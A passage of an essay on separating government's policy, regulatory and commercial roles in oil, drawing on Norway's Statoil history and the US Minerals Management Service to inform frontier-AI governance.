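# Separating government's policy, regulatory and commercial roles: what oil can teach AI governance

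## The three roles and how Norway divided them

Governments with oil usually decide how fast companies may drill and check that the drilling is safe, and many also own a company that drills. Separation of functions means giving these jobs to different public bodies. The main question is whether the body that polices an activity should also profit from it or promote it. Since 1972 Norway has kept its oil regulators out of the oil business, though they have also helped to promote the industry, and development agencies came to call this arrangement the Norwegian Model. Other countries have gone back and forth. The United States, for example, dissolved its offshore oil agency in 2010, partly because its missions conflicted, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026). In July 2026 the Interior Department put offshore leasing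 and safety back into one bureau, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*.

The policy role is setting the goals, the laws and the pace of development. A parliament exercises it when it opens a stretch of sea to drilling. The regulatory role is applying the rules to those who do the work, through inspections, tests, permits and penalties. An inspector exercises it by stopping production on a platform until the crew replaces a faulty valve. The commercial role is investing in, owning or running the business for the state's gain, as a national oil company does when it drills a well and sells what it produces.

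Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. People mostly use the term for private firms, whose engineers supply an inspectorate's data and whose view of what is reasonable it slowly adopts. A state's own company can capture a regulator more directly. If the inspector who finds a cracked weld and the manager who needs the platform producing on schedule answer to the same chief, the repair may be delayed even if nobody takes a bribe. A combined agency, one public body that holds two or more of the roles, faces a goal conflict whenever serving one aim means sacrificing the other.

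### How Norway chose its design

Norway had to decide quickly. The American company Phillips Petroleum discovered the large Ekofisk field in the Norwegian North Sea in late 1969, when the Ministry of Industry's oil licensing office had only a handful of staff. On 18 September 1970, Per Borten's centre-right coalition appointed a commission, chaired by the engineer Knud-Endre Knudsen, to work out how the state should organise itself.

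The commission first looked at how other states organised their oil industries. *Possible and impossible oil company models*, Gjerde's history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, lists France, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Iraq, Iran, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Venezuela. Some of these, including Mexico, had nationalised the whole industry, which the Norwegian government did not consider doing. The European states all separated administration from business. A ministry or agency handled administration, while the state's role in the business ranged from an indirect interest in Dutch gas to full ownership of Italy's ENI. The commission adopted this separation and also divided administration into policy and regulation.

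Its report came out on 24 March 1971, a week after the Borten government resigned in a quarrel over relations with the European Community. Under the proposal, the Ministry of Industry would handle oil policy and legislation and award licences. A "continental shelf" directorate would prepare cases for the ministry, administer the licence agreements under delegated authority, and exercise technical and financial control over the companies. A state oil company would manage the state's commercial interests in oil. It would operate under ordinary company law, and its board would be free to make commercial decisions within clear political instructions.

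The new Labour government accepted the three-way division but objected to the company that Knudsen's commission had proposed, a holding company that would own shares in subsidiaries and drill nothing itself. Finn Lied, the industry minister, and his junior minister Arve Johnsen wanted a working oil company that would learn by doing. *The Iraqi Connection* (Thomassen 2025) shows that most of the ministry's own oil officials were wary of this, fearing that Norway would commit too much to oil and scare off foreign companies that were doing good work. The exception was Farouk Al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist who had worked for the foreign-owned consortium in Iraq and had concluded that a state without its own technical knowledge controls very little. In 1972 he and a colleague, the lawyer Dieter Schaubert, spent a week in a coastal cabin drafting the bill. Thomassen cannot say how much Al-Kasim's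 arguments mattered to Lied, since Labour politicians had wanted an active company before they spoke to him.

Gjerde's *Winning agreement on a state oil company* traces the bill through the Storting, Norway's parliament. The government presented it on 17 March 1972. It made the directorate responsible for gathering geological data and ensuring that companies obeyed the rules, including those on safety and the working environment. The Conservatives distrusted the idea of a state oil company but settled for trying to limit its freedom of action. Members fought mainly over location, which is why the debate ran into a second day. Stavanger won with 75 votes, against 49 for Trondheim and 20 for Bergen. On 14 June 1972 the Storting unanimously approved the directorate and the company, soon to be named Statoil.

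The roles were less separate than the diagram suggests. The industry minister, whose ministry awarded the licences, also served as the company's general meeting and so elected its directors. The bill also had the company carry out geological surveys for the directorate. Two of the politicians behind the design later led Statoil. Johnsen became its first chief executive a few months after the vote, and Lied became its chairman in 1974.

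As far as these histories show, politicians divided the roles because they wanted national control over a foreign-run industry and wanted to keep political decisions apart from administrative ones, not because they feared capture. The argument about conflicts of interest is easier to find in later writers. Thurber, Hults and Heller, in *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, credit the division with providing useful checks and balances, and with letting Statoil concentrate on business while other bodies regulated it along with the other companies. Havtil, the Norwegian safety regulator, has "no doubt" that the clear roles were critical to success in both safety and resource management, though it is itself a product of the arrangement. Thurber and Istad are more cautious in *Norway's Evolving Champion*, holding that the country's success rested on much more than the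 formal split.

### One field, from empty sea to tax bill

Norway's Petroleum Act gives the state ownership of all subsea petroleum, including any not yet discovered, and forbids anyone else to look for it or produce it without a licence. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate publishes the Act in English as *Act 29 November 1996 No. 72 relating to petroleum activities* (1996).

Before drilling can begin in an area, the Storting, Norway's parliament, must decide whether to open it. The Ministry of Energy first assesses how drilling would affect the environment, other industries and the local economy, and anyone with an interest gets at least three months to comment.

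The next step is licensing, which Norskpetroleum.no's *The Petroleum Act and the licensing system* describes. In a new area, oil companies nominate the blocks they would like the government to offer. The Offshore Directorate, successor to the directorate of 1972, checks the nominations against its own reading of the geology and sends the ministry a recommendation. The government chooses the blocks, takes applications and awards each licence to a group of companies, with the formal award made by the King in Council, the cabinet meeting with the monarch. The ministry names one company in the group as operator to run the daily work, and the government may keep a share of the licence for the state. In well-explored areas the procedure is the same without the nominations. The ministry completed such a round in January 2026, with 57 licences, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Renews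 Commitment to Offshore Oil & Gas* (2026). Equinor, formerly Statoil, received shares in 35 of them and became operator of 17, according to Offshore Energy's *19 oil & gas players widen their offshore acreage in Norwegian waters*. The state took a direct share in 20, according to the annual report of Petoro, the company that manages such shares.

The licence group now has up to ten years to explore, with a compulsory work programme. It needs a permit from the Offshore Directorate to drill. If it finds enough oil, it sends the ministry a plan for development and operation, covering economics, engineering, safety and the environment, and an assessment of the likely impacts. The directorate advises the ministry, which decides after putting the biggest projects before the Storting. Until the ministry approves the plan, the companies need its consent to start building or sign substantial contracts.

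The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) supervises safety, emergency preparedness and working conditions offshore. The Norwegian Environment Agency enforces the pollution law. The Offshore Directorate remains responsible for resource management, which covers which deposits companies develop, who drills them and how much they recover.

The companies in the group own the oil in proportion to their shares. Where the state has kept a direct share, Petoro pays the state's part of the costs and collects its part of the income. Equinor sells its own oil and pays the state dividends, as it does its other shareholders. The Petroleum Tax Office, part of the tax administration under the Ministry of Finance, then taxes the companies' profits. Norskpetroleum.no's *The government's revenues* puts ordinary company tax at 22 per cent and the special petroleum tax at 71.8 per cent. On an extra 100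 kroner of profit, company tax takes 22 kroner. The company deducts that amount before the special tax applies, so the special tax takes 56 of the remaining 78 kroner, bringing the total tax to 78 kroner.

The official estimate of the state's net cash flow from petroleum in 2025 was 656 billion kroner. Taxes on profit made up 373 billion of that, the state's direct shares in fields 239 billion, and Equinor's dividend 35 billion. The state therefore has a large financial interest in the activity its own agencies regulate, whichever agency holds the shares.

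### The bodies today

More bodies share the work now than in 1972. The table follows the official outline in Norskpetroleum.no's *State organisation of petroleum activities*.

| Body | Answers to | Main role | Work in oil and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Energy | The government, and through it the Storting | Policy | Runs the licensing system, approves field plans, oversees both regulators |
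| Norwegian Offshore Directorate | Ministry of Energy | Regulatory (resource management) | Advises the ministry, grants drilling permits, keeps the shelf's data |
| Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) | Ministry of Energy | Regulatory (safety) | Supervises safety, emergency preparedness and the working environment |
| Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries | The government, and through it the Storting | Commercial, as owner | Manages the state's ownership of Equinor and Petoro |
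| Petoro | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries | Commercial | Manages the state's direct shares in fields, with about 80 staff |
| Equinor | Its shareholders, of which the state holds 67 per cent | Commercial | Operates about 70 per cent of Norwegian oil and gas production |
| Gassco | Ministry of Energy | Neutral operator | Runs the gas pipelines for their owners, without profit or loss |
| Ministry of Finance | The government, and through it the Storting | Policy on tax and savings | Oversees petroleum tax and the fund that invests the revenue |

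Which ministry each body answers to matters as much as which role it has. Dośpiał-Borysiak's *Model of State Management of Petroleum Sector* shows that as late as 2017 the petroleum ministry both set oil policy and managed the state's holdings in Statoil and Petoro. The minister who awarded licences was therefore also responsible for their biggest recipient. The trade ministry has since taken over both holdings, leaving only Gassco with the energy ministry. This change tightened the 1972 design, but it came more than four decades late. The safety regulator has moved in the other direction. It answered to a labour ministry when it became a separate agency in 2004, and it now answers to the energy ministry, which wants the oil produced.

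### Separate from the company, subordinate to the minister

The Norwegian Offshore Directorate is separate from Equinor and can refuse it a permit as it can any other company, but it is not fully independent of ministers, who set its goals and give it instructions. The directorate's *About us* page describes it as an agency that reports to the Ministry of Energy and advises it. Each year the ministry sends it a letter with its budget and instructions. The letter for 2026, *Tildelingsbrev til Sokkeldirektoratet for 2026* (Norwegian Ministry of Energy, 2026), sets out goals, priorities and performance measures, and attaches a calendar of reports and meetings. Havtil works under a similar letter, and its priorities for 2026 have to support the ministry's targets.

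The directorate also favours oil production. Its primary objective is to help create the greatest possible value for Norwegian society from oil and gas, and it calls itself a driving force for realising as much of the shelf's potential as possible. It must also take account of safety, the environment and emissions. The Petroleum Act likewise requires companies to recover as much of the oil in each deposit as prudent engineering and sound economics allow. Whether this creates a goal conflict depends on what the directorate is asked to do. A body that aims for high recovery is well suited to stopping companies from extracting the easy oil and abandoning the rest. It is badly placed to judge whether a field should go ahead at all, but the ministry makes that decision.

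In November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the government's approvals of three offshore fields were invalid because the government had not adequately considered the environment, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Three Offshore Oilfield Approvals* (2026). The fields may keep operating, but the government must ensure that new ones fit its emissions policy, as Norway's News in English reported in *Energy minister can still develop Norway’s oil and gas industry* (2026). Dividing the roles in 1972 protected the regulator from the state's oil company but not from the minister. The checks on the minister are parliament and the courts, which are outside that division.

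Governments are now in a similar position with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They fund its development, buy it for their own offices and armed forces, test it for dangerous abilities, and have begun to take shares in companies that supply it. Few have decided which of these jobs one public body can safely combine.

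## Keeping the state oil company under control

The 1972 division placed Statoil outside the ministry that oversaw it, but the company still got its way there. Krogh's *Curbing the cash flow* describes a strained relationship between Statoil and the petroleum ministry by the early 1980s. Ministry officials felt that the company had overridden them several times by winning approval from politicians who took no account of the ministry's assessments.

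A national oil company has several advantages over its overseers. It runs the fields, so it knows what they cost and what they will yield, and ministers have to rely on its figures. It has cash, which suppliers and coastal towns want it to spend locally. The politicians who created it want it to succeed, so they award it good acreage, which brings it more knowledge and more cash. This kind of regulatory capture is hard to spot, because for much of that time the company really is carrying out government policy.

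Norway corrected the problem piecemeal over about thirty years. Each reform changed only some of the ways the company and the state were linked, whether through money, information, votes or appointments.

### Half of every licence

In 1973 the state began giving Statoil 50 per cent of each new production licence. The other companies in the group paid Statoil's share of the exploration costs, so it owned half of any oil they found without losing money on dry wells. These terms appear in the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *Ownership of Statoil and future management of the SDFI*, the bill that reorganised the arrangement in 2001. From 1974 the state could also raise its holding once a field proved commercial, and Statoil exercised that option on the state's behalf, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Statoil as a red thread in Norway's oil model* (2019).

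Statoil also received good acreage. The government had been holding back promising blocks since 1969 and began to award them in 1973, when Statoil existed to receive them. Two of the blocks were next to Britain's Brent field, and the companies awarded them found the giant Statfjord field there. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum notes that the fight over these two blocks began while Arve Johnsen, later Statoil's first chief executive, was still a junior minister.

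Statoil also did work that belonged to the regulatory role. It had the right and the duty to submit proposals to the ministry on whether to approve development plans, when to use the option to raise the state's share and, in special cases, who should take over as operator. The ministry made the decisions, but Statoil had a financial stake in them.

Much of this was deliberate. Norwegian companies had received only 9 per cent of the awards in the first licensing round, in 1965, and Labour saw Statoil as the way to change that. The state also had controls over the company. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, a ministry working group proposed quarterly reports and an extra general meeting each November to review the next year's budget. Statoil's articles of association required its board to bring any matter of political importance to the minister. Its annual report on its plans became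 the basis of a White Paper, which the Storting debated before the financial year began. Lavik points out in *Keeping parliament informed* that the foreign operators of the earlier Ekofisk and Frigg fields had disclosed far less to the public. But Statoil supplied all the figures in these reports.

### The reform of 1985

Forecasts from 1980 and 1981, which assumed high oil prices and rapid development, implied that Statoil could control a third of the government's revenues by 2000, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Mellbye commission* (2019). Kåre Willoch's Conservatives, who took office in 1981, feared a "state within the state". In February 1982 they appointed a commission under a Supreme Court judge, Jens Christian Mellbye. Labour dismissed the inquiry as made to order, and the mandate did follow the Conservatives' oil programme closely. In March 1984, however, Labour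 offered to negotiate. The parties reached a compromise in four meetings, the Storting approved it that June, and it took effect on 1 January 1985.

The reform split most of Statoil's licence holdings between the company and the state's direct financial interest (SDFI), whose costs and income pass through the national budget. Petoro puts the transfer at about half of Statoil's licence interests, but in some fields it was far larger. At Gullfaks, Statoil's share fell from 85 per cent to 12, so 73 of every 100 kroner the field earned now went straight to the Treasury.

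The reform also took away Statoil's majority and sole veto in the licence groups, so it needed at least one partner to get a decision through. But in most licences, Statoil could still carry a decision alone on matters of major importance to the country if it voted as the minister had instructed.

The reforms did not change the arrangements for information, and the minister still chose the board, apart from the employees' representatives. Statoil managed the state's new shares, cast a single vote for the state's holding and its own, and sold the state's oil along with its own. Krogh notes that the reformers proposed nothing to strengthen political control of the company, because they wanted to protect its commercial freedom and keep business separate from administration.

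The reform took years to shift oil revenue from Statoil to the state. Labour accepted the compromise on condition that Statoil keep its full holding in Statfjord, which was cheap to run and its largest source of income. As Meland (2019) explains in *Clipping Statoil's wings and the Statfjord effect*, Statoil went on collecting from Statfjord while the state paid most of the bill for expensive new developments such as Oseberg, Gullfaks and Troll. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and by 1988 the Treasury's net cash flow from petroleum was almost zero. Kvadsheim notes in *From Statoil to the State* that the reform even increased Statoil's cash flow from Gullfaks in the short term.

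The direct interest eventually paid off. In 2000 prices, its net cash flow rose from zero in 1994 to 37 billion kroner in 1996. By the end of 1999, the state had invested 302 billion kroner through it and received a net return of 82 billion.

### Mongstad

Giving the Treasury a share of the income did not help ministers see what Statoil was doing with the rest. In 1984 the Storting approved a 4.2 billion kroner expansion of Statoil's refinery at Mongstad, north of Bergen, with a new crude oil terminal. Statoil's partner, Norsk Hydro, pulled out of the expansion in October 1985. That year, before its engineers had completed the design, Statoil also decided to finish three months early, which meant doing several parts of the work at once.

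The estimated cost of the refinery and terminal together then rose repeatedly. Statoil's 1987 plan, which went to the Storting, put it at about 6.8 billion. The board heard estimates of about 9 billion in June 1987 and 10.6 billion in late September. In April 1988 a new chief executive told a new board that the cost had passed 12 billion, with 63 per cent of the work done. Stangeland's *When an iceberg grew into a mong* cites the official report's finding that management had known as early as 1985 that the budget would be exceeded. Johnsen dated the first signs to early 1987.

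Newspapers put the overrun on their front pages in September 1987. The Auditor General then criticised the company's board and management, the petroleum ministry and its minister. Eide describes the resignations day by day in *Arve Johnsen's departure*. On 19 November the deputy chair, Vidkunn Hveding, who had started the 1985 reform as petroleum minister, moved that Johnsen should go. Most of the directors refused. The next day Hveding resigned, along with the chair, Inge Johansen, and four other directors. The Conservative leader warned that the prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, risked her own position unless she dismissed either Johnsen or the minister. Johnsen offered his resignation on 22 November.

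The overrun alone is weak evidence that the state had lost control of Statoil. Statfjord had run far over budget in the 1970s under Mobil, a private operator. Politicians also had their own reasons for wanting the refinery, including regional jobs, and it would probably have closed without the expansion. The late warning is stronger evidence. The board sat between the managers who knew the cost and the minister who answered for it, and it admitted that its routines with the chief executive had been inadequate.

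After Mongstad, the people in charge changed, but the minister's sources of information stayed much the same. In 1999 the ministry removed another Statoil board after the cost of developing the Åsgard fields went 17 billion kroner over a budget of 28.5 billion (*Norway's Storting to debate Åsgard cost*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1999). The power to dismiss a board lets the owner punish failures it already knows about, but is much less useful for discovering them.

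### The listing of 2001, Petoro and Gassco

In August 1999 Statoil's board told the minister that the state would find it ever harder to be legislator, regulator, tax collector and owner at once, because the roles had conflicting goals. The board also complained about having to manage the state's direct stakes in oil fields. The rules required Statoil to choose whatever was best for the company and the state combined, even when another choice would have earned the company more, and the state's reserves were by then three times Statoil's. The complaint was fair, but Statoil stood to gain from the remedy it wanted, which was a stock market listing and ownership of all or much of the state's stakes.

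The government agreed to the listing but refused most of the rest, saying that a merged company would be too strong on the Norwegian shelf. In 2001 it sold 15 per cent of its direct interest to Statoil and 6.5 per cent to Hydro and other companies, and kept the remainder. The bill proposed that the state keep at least two-thirds of Statoil's shares.

After the company was listed on the stock exchange, the minister no longer picked the directors but voted for members of a corporate assembly, which elected the board. The minister also lost the power to demand a higher dividend than the board proposed or to overrule the assembly on large investments. The state could see from the daily share price how investors valued the company, but the company's duty to bring politically important matters to the minister had to end, since the state was now one shareholder among many. Ministers accepted less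 control in exchange for a clearer division of roles.

The state founded Petoro on 9 May 2001 to manage its remaining direct interest in oil and gas. Statoil could no longer vote the state's shares, and Petoro took its own seat in the licence groups, with the same rights as any other partner. This also changed who received some of the information. Petoro's board inherited the duty to bring important matters to the minister. The ministry deliberately gave Petoro less expertise than an ordinary oil company, expecting it to hire advisers. Statoil continued to sell the state's oil and gas under Petoro's supervision.

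Gassco took over the management of Norway's gas pipelines. Statoil had managed 94 per cent of their capacity, measured by the length and size of the lines. Whoever manages the pipelines learns what every producer plans to send through them and influences which new ones get built, so the ministry wanted a manager with no gas of its own to sell. It left ownership of the pipelines unchanged and let the companies that maintained them continue under contract.

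Claes (2002), in *Statoil*, found that the core of the old model had survived these changes, with the state still dominant in both regulating and operating the sector. For decades the government could also check what Statoil told it against what Norsk Hydro, a competitor, told it. This informal check disappeared in 2007, when the companies merged their oil businesses. *Oil and gas in the capitals*, in World Oil, warned that the merged company would have an even greater advantage over the government in insight and money.

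### A different ministry for the shares

Since the trade ministry took over the state's shares, the energy minister has continued to award licences to Equinor without being responsible for its dividend. The trade ministry holds 67 per cent of the votes, enough to approve a merger or change the company's articles without any other shareholder's support. The separation is incomplete, since both ministers sit in the same cabinet. According to Norskpetroleum.no, the energy ministry also consults the trade ministry on licence awards, though it does so because of the fisheries.

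It may matter more that the state seldom uses its votes to direct the company. *Explaining State Ownership in Listed Companies in Norway* traces this habit to a political compromise, under which Norwegians trusted the state as a passive owner but distrusted it as an active industrialist. Politicians sometimes forget the compromise. In about 2008 Ola Borten Moe, then a young Centre Party politician, said the government could stop Statoil's investment in Canadian oil sands "whenever we want". By 2011 he was oil minister (Pitt, 2011, *New Norwegian oil minister adds to Statoil oil-sands uncertainty*), but under the 2001 rules he could not simply have ordered the company to stop investing.

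The state's passive ownership of Equinor proved costly in the United States. In 2020 a parliamentary hearing examined the company's American losses, which NewsInEnglish.no's *Oil ministers and Equinor grilled* (2020) put at 232.7 billion kroner. Svein Rennemo, a former chairman, told the hearing that the board should have said no. Per-Kristian Foss, a Conservative who had called for Johnsen's dismissal in 1987, complained that the petroleum ministry had never questioned the foreign ventures. According to NewsInEnglish.no, when state financial authorities recommended more detailed reports on the American business, Equinor refused and the ministry did not back the request. A trade ministry might ask harder questions because it has no licensing policy to defend, or weaker ones because it is further from the oil business.

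Cheon (2015), in *On Whose Terms*, studied why some governments let their national oil companies make costly and risky investments abroad more readily than others. A government's consent can't be observed directly, so Cheon used the frequency of foreign deals, both purchases of oil and gas assets and joint ventures, as a stand-in. The statistical analysis, covering 2002 to 2013, relates the number of deals to how many veto players (people or bodies able to block a policy) a country has and to whether one ministry runs the energy sector or several bodies share it. Cheon then used case studies of China, India, Russia, Brazil and Norway to look for the mechanism.

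Cheon argues that veto players make a government willing to restrain its company, but that it can do so only if the energy sector is well organised. Where several bodies have overlapping powers, the company can exploit their failure to coordinate and escape scrutiny, especially where no single energy ministry has overall charge. Counting deals does not separate sound purchases from foolish ones, and governments that organise energy differently also differ in many other ways, so the effect of organisation is hard to isolate.

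The argument is still a useful warning that more agencies don't always mean more control. Dividing the roles helps when each body has its own job, but overlapping jobs make it easier for the company to avoid scrutiny. Norway's American losses fit the theory poorly, though, because a single petroleum ministry was responsible for both oil policy and the state's shares while the losses built up, and it questioned the company too little.

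### The fund

Oil income can distort a state's judgement even when its oil company behaves well. In the early 1980s petroleum provided about a fifth of Norway's state revenue. Norway first tried to limit this income by limiting production. In 1974 politicians settled on a moderate pace of 50 to 90 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year, with the finance minister proposing the higher figure and the opposition the lower, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Political management of Norway's oil sector* (2018).

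The oil fund, now called the Government Pension Fund Global, separates the state's oil income from its spending. The state pays in its whole net cash flow from petroleum and each year takes out what it needs to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget. The Ministry of Finance is responsible for the fund, and Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it. The fund received its first deposit in 1996, held about 220 billion kroner at the end of 1999, and had passed 12,000 billion by the end of 2021.

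Norway pays its oil income into a fund, which helps in two ways. The energy ministry and its regulators have no claim on the money, so approving a new field does not enlarge their budgets. And because oil income reaches the national budget only as a visible transfer, a government can leave oil in the ground for a year without having to close hospitals. The state still has an interest in producing more, since every extra barrel makes the fund larger. The fund also came 24 years after Statoil, so it cannot explain how Norway handled its early oil years.

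### Politics or the chart

Thurber and Istad, in *Norway's Evolving Champion*, give Norway's politics and its officials most of the credit for keeping Statoil under control. When Norway found oil, it already had a mature democracy and a civil service experienced in regulating other natural resources. Its politicians worried more about losing control of the industry than about maximising revenue. Its civil servants developed their own knowledge of petroleum, and its political parties argued publicly over Statoil.

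The 1972 division of policy, regulatory and commercial roles played little direct part in the 1985 reform of Statoil or in the resignations over Mongstad. The reform followed a change of government, and the officials whom Statoil had bypassed supported it. Newspapers, the Auditor General and the opposition forced the resignations.

Thurber and Istad also see a benefit in the company's freedom. Statoil faced few consequences for failure, which made it expensive but let it take a long view of technology. Its engineers made breakthroughs that helped to build a Norwegian service industry. Tighter control might have prevented some of the overruns, but also some of the inventions. Thurber and Istad don't think any reform can cut the ties between the state and such a large company in such a small country. In 2014, Labour's energy spokesman still said it would be a bad idea to distance Statoil further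 from the state (NewsInEnglish.no, 2014).

The argument for dividing the roles is that it gave officials a position independent of Statoil. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, on which Thurber also worked, credits the division with reducing conflicts of interest. Statoil could override the ministry's assessments, but the people who wrote them did not work for Statoil. In a combined agency, those people might have reported to Johnsen, and the strained relationship that the Conservatives discovered in 1981 would not have existed. Still, Norway had competent officials, open politics and divided roles at the same time, so its history alone cannot show how much each contributed. Separating their effects requires comparison with countries that had one without the others.

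## One agency with conflicting aims: the American offshore regulator

The United States also had experienced officials and open political argument, but from 1982 to 2010 it kept its offshore oil roles in one agency, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected what they owed and inspected their rigs. The federal government owned no oil company, so its commercial interest was that of a landlord. It took bids for each tract of seabed, then collected rent until the tract produced oil and a royalty on the oil after that.

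In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. Within a month the Interior Department had decided to break up its offshore regulator because the agency's missions conflicted. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a Harvard dissertation that later became a book, tested that diagnosis on federal agencies in general and on this one. It found that combined agencies did perform worse on average, but that the most popular account of what went wrong offshore did not fit the evidence well.

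### How one aim crowds out another

An agency has limited staff, and the politicians who fund it notice some results more readily than others. Royalties come in regularly, and anyone can compare the total with last year's. Lease sales happen on set dates and raise sums that the agency can announce. An inspector who prevents a blowout has no visible result to show for it. Staff therefore drift towards work that others can measure, especially when their pay or next job depends on it. Managers encourage this because measurable work is easier to supervise.

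Neglect of safety can go unnoticed for a long time because major blowouts are rare. Offshore drilling and production in federal waters spilled almost 380,000 barrels between 1965 and 1970, but only about 10,000 between 1992 and 1997. Careful regulation may explain the drop, though a careless regulator could also have had six years with so little spilled. Carrigan, who collected the figures, warns against treating them as proof that companies were operating safely.

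Conflicting aims can also confuse an agency's staff. Staff at the Social Security Administration had seen themselves as advocates for people claiming benefits, and they lost that sense of purpose when they also had to judge disability claims. The US Forest Service had to both protect wildlife and produce timber. It avoided the confusion by putting timber first and hiring and training its rangers accordingly, so they knew what to do, but wildlife suffered.

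The usual advice is to split such an agency. Carrigan objects that two aims can conflict even when the daily work behind them overlaps. One environmental study of a stretch of seabed can help officials decide whether to lease it and what precautions drillers should take there. After a split, both agencies may pay for the same study, or one may never see it.

### A model of the trade-off

Carrigan turned this objection into a mathematical model. In the model, a legislature has a fixed budget for two goals, preventing a large oil spill and collecting a set sum in revenue. Conditions outside anyone's control determine whether money spent on either goal does any good that year. A jump in the oil price, for instance, makes an hour of auditing more productive because there is more oil to tax, but an hour of inspection less productive because there is more drilling to watch.

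A combined agency sees the conditions for both goals before it spends, so it can move its people to where they will do the most good. With two agencies, the legislature must fix each budget in advance, and neither agency can lend money to the other. But a combined agency doesn't know for certain which goal the legislature values more, a problem that a single-purpose agency doesn't have.

This example uses Carrigan's structure with invented numbers. Suppose the legislature values a year with enough revenue and no spill at 200 points, a year with no spill but too little revenue at 80, a year with enough revenue but a spill at 20, and a year that meets neither goal at zero. The chance of achieving a goal equals its share of the budget when conditions favour it, and is zero otherwise. In every eight years, conditions favour both goals in three, neither in three, only safety in one and only revenue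 in one.

With two agencies, the legislature does best by giving 90 per cent of the money to safety. In a year that favours both goals, it has a 9 per cent chance of achieving both, an 81 per cent chance of safety alone and a 1 per cent chance of revenue alone. Such a year is worth 18 + 64.8 + 0.2 = 83 points. A year that favours only safety is worth 90 per cent of 80, or 72, and a year that favours only revenue is worth 10 per cent of 20, or 2. Over eight years the total is 3 × 83 + 72 + 2 = 323.

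A combined agency can spend its whole budget on whichever goal has a chance of success, so the two years that favour only one goal are worth 80 and 20 instead of 72 and 2. In the years that favour both goals, the result depends on what the agency thinks the legislature wants.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Share spent on safety when conditions favour both goals | Points over eight years |
|---|---|---|
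| One agency that knows safety matters more | 80% | 352 |
| One agency that can't tell which goal matters more | 50% | 325 |
| Two agencies with budgets fixed in advance | 90% | 323 |
| One agency that wrongly believes revenue matters more | 20% | 244 |

Combining the roles works better when the gain from coordination exceeds the loss from unclear goals. Here a well-informed combined agency beats two agencies by 29 points, 26 of which come from lopsided years, when conditions help one goal and hurt the other. A combined agency that doesn't know the legislature's priorities does about as well as two agencies, and one that has them backwards does far worse. If conditions always helped or hurt both goals together, a combined agency could at best equal two separate ones.

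The model leaves out much of what worries people about combined agencies. Its officials never take gifts or hope for a job in the industry. They try faithfully to give the legislature what it wants, so if the legislature wants oil more than safety, an agency that delivers oil has succeeded. The model also assumes that separate agencies can't share what they know, although real ones can.

### Scores for 144 agencies

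To find out whether combined agencies do worse, Carrigan used ratings from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which rated almost every federal programme from 2002 to 2008, under George W. Bush. Carrigan took the part of each rating that measured whether the programme had met its goals and matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

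Of these agencies, 38 combined regulation with other work, 11 only regulated and 95 did not regulate. On a scale of 0 to 100, the combined regulators averaged 47.9, the pure regulators 63.3 and the non-regulators 56.2. The combined regulators scored about 24 per cent below the pure regulators and 15 per cent below the non-regulators. A Cato Institute review of the book gives these gaps as 32 and 17 per cent, but according to the dissertation's averages, those figures are how much higher the pure regulators and non-regulators scored than the combined regulators.

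The gap remained about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for agencies' funding and political leanings, and it was the same size in a comparison of agencies within the same department. Carrigan also tested six mixtures of other kinds of work, such as grants or research with something else, and found no clear penalty in five of them.

Two findings fit poorly with the idea that combined agencies neglect regulation in favour of other work. Combined agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, so they did both jobs about equally badly. Confusion about goals also explained little of the performance gap. In surveys of federal employees, 29 per cent of staff in combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against 32 per cent in the other two groups. Allowing for this difference reduced the gap by only 14 per cent. Carrigan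 suspects that the difficulty of coordinating different kinds of work explains some of the remainder. That is plausible, but the data do not measure coordination, and Congress may also have given combined agencies harder jobs.

The ratings are weak evidence. The executive branch rated its own agencies, which took part in the process and could appeal. An agency with modest goals could score well. Conservative agencies also scored higher under the conservative administration that gave the ratings. A conservative shift about as large as the difference between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with an extra 11 points, more than the whole difference associated with combining roles. Carrigan controlled for political leaning but could not remove every bias of this kind. The comparison with pure regulators also rests on only 11 agencies.

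Above all, the ratings measured progress towards written goals, which a regulator can meet for years before a disaster. They are modest evidence that agencies perform somewhat worse when they combine regulation with other work, but they don't show that safety in particular suffers.

### An agency created to end a division

The Minerals Management Service was created to remedy a division of roles between agencies. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected federal royalties through 11 regional offices. A commission of inquiry reported that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies were taking oil from the fields without reporting it. Offshore, the Bureau of Land Management prepared and sold the leases, and the Geological Survey then supervised them. The House Appropriations Committee complained that this split had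 caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

In January 1982 the interior secretary, James Watt, created the new agency to collect the royalties. Later that year he moved the offshore work of both older bodies into it. Congress approved, as did its auditors, who had already urged Interior to consider combining the work.

The new agency still kept some of its work separate. The Geological Survey had neglected revenue in favour of science, so Watt's agency put its accountants in their own division, headquartered near Denver. Engineers, scientists and inspectors worked in the offshore division, mostly around the Gulf of Mexico. This was still the pattern in 2008, when 56 per cent of accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and less than 0.5 per cent in Louisiana. Among engineers and investigators, 5 per cent worked in Colorado and 69 per cent in Louisiana.

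Leasing and safety had suffered from being too separate, so the agency combined them. The people who chose which tracts to offer worked in the same division as the people who inspected the rigs, and they used many of the same studies. The agency therefore kept some functions strictly separate and closely combined others, in each case responding to an earlier failure.

### After the spill

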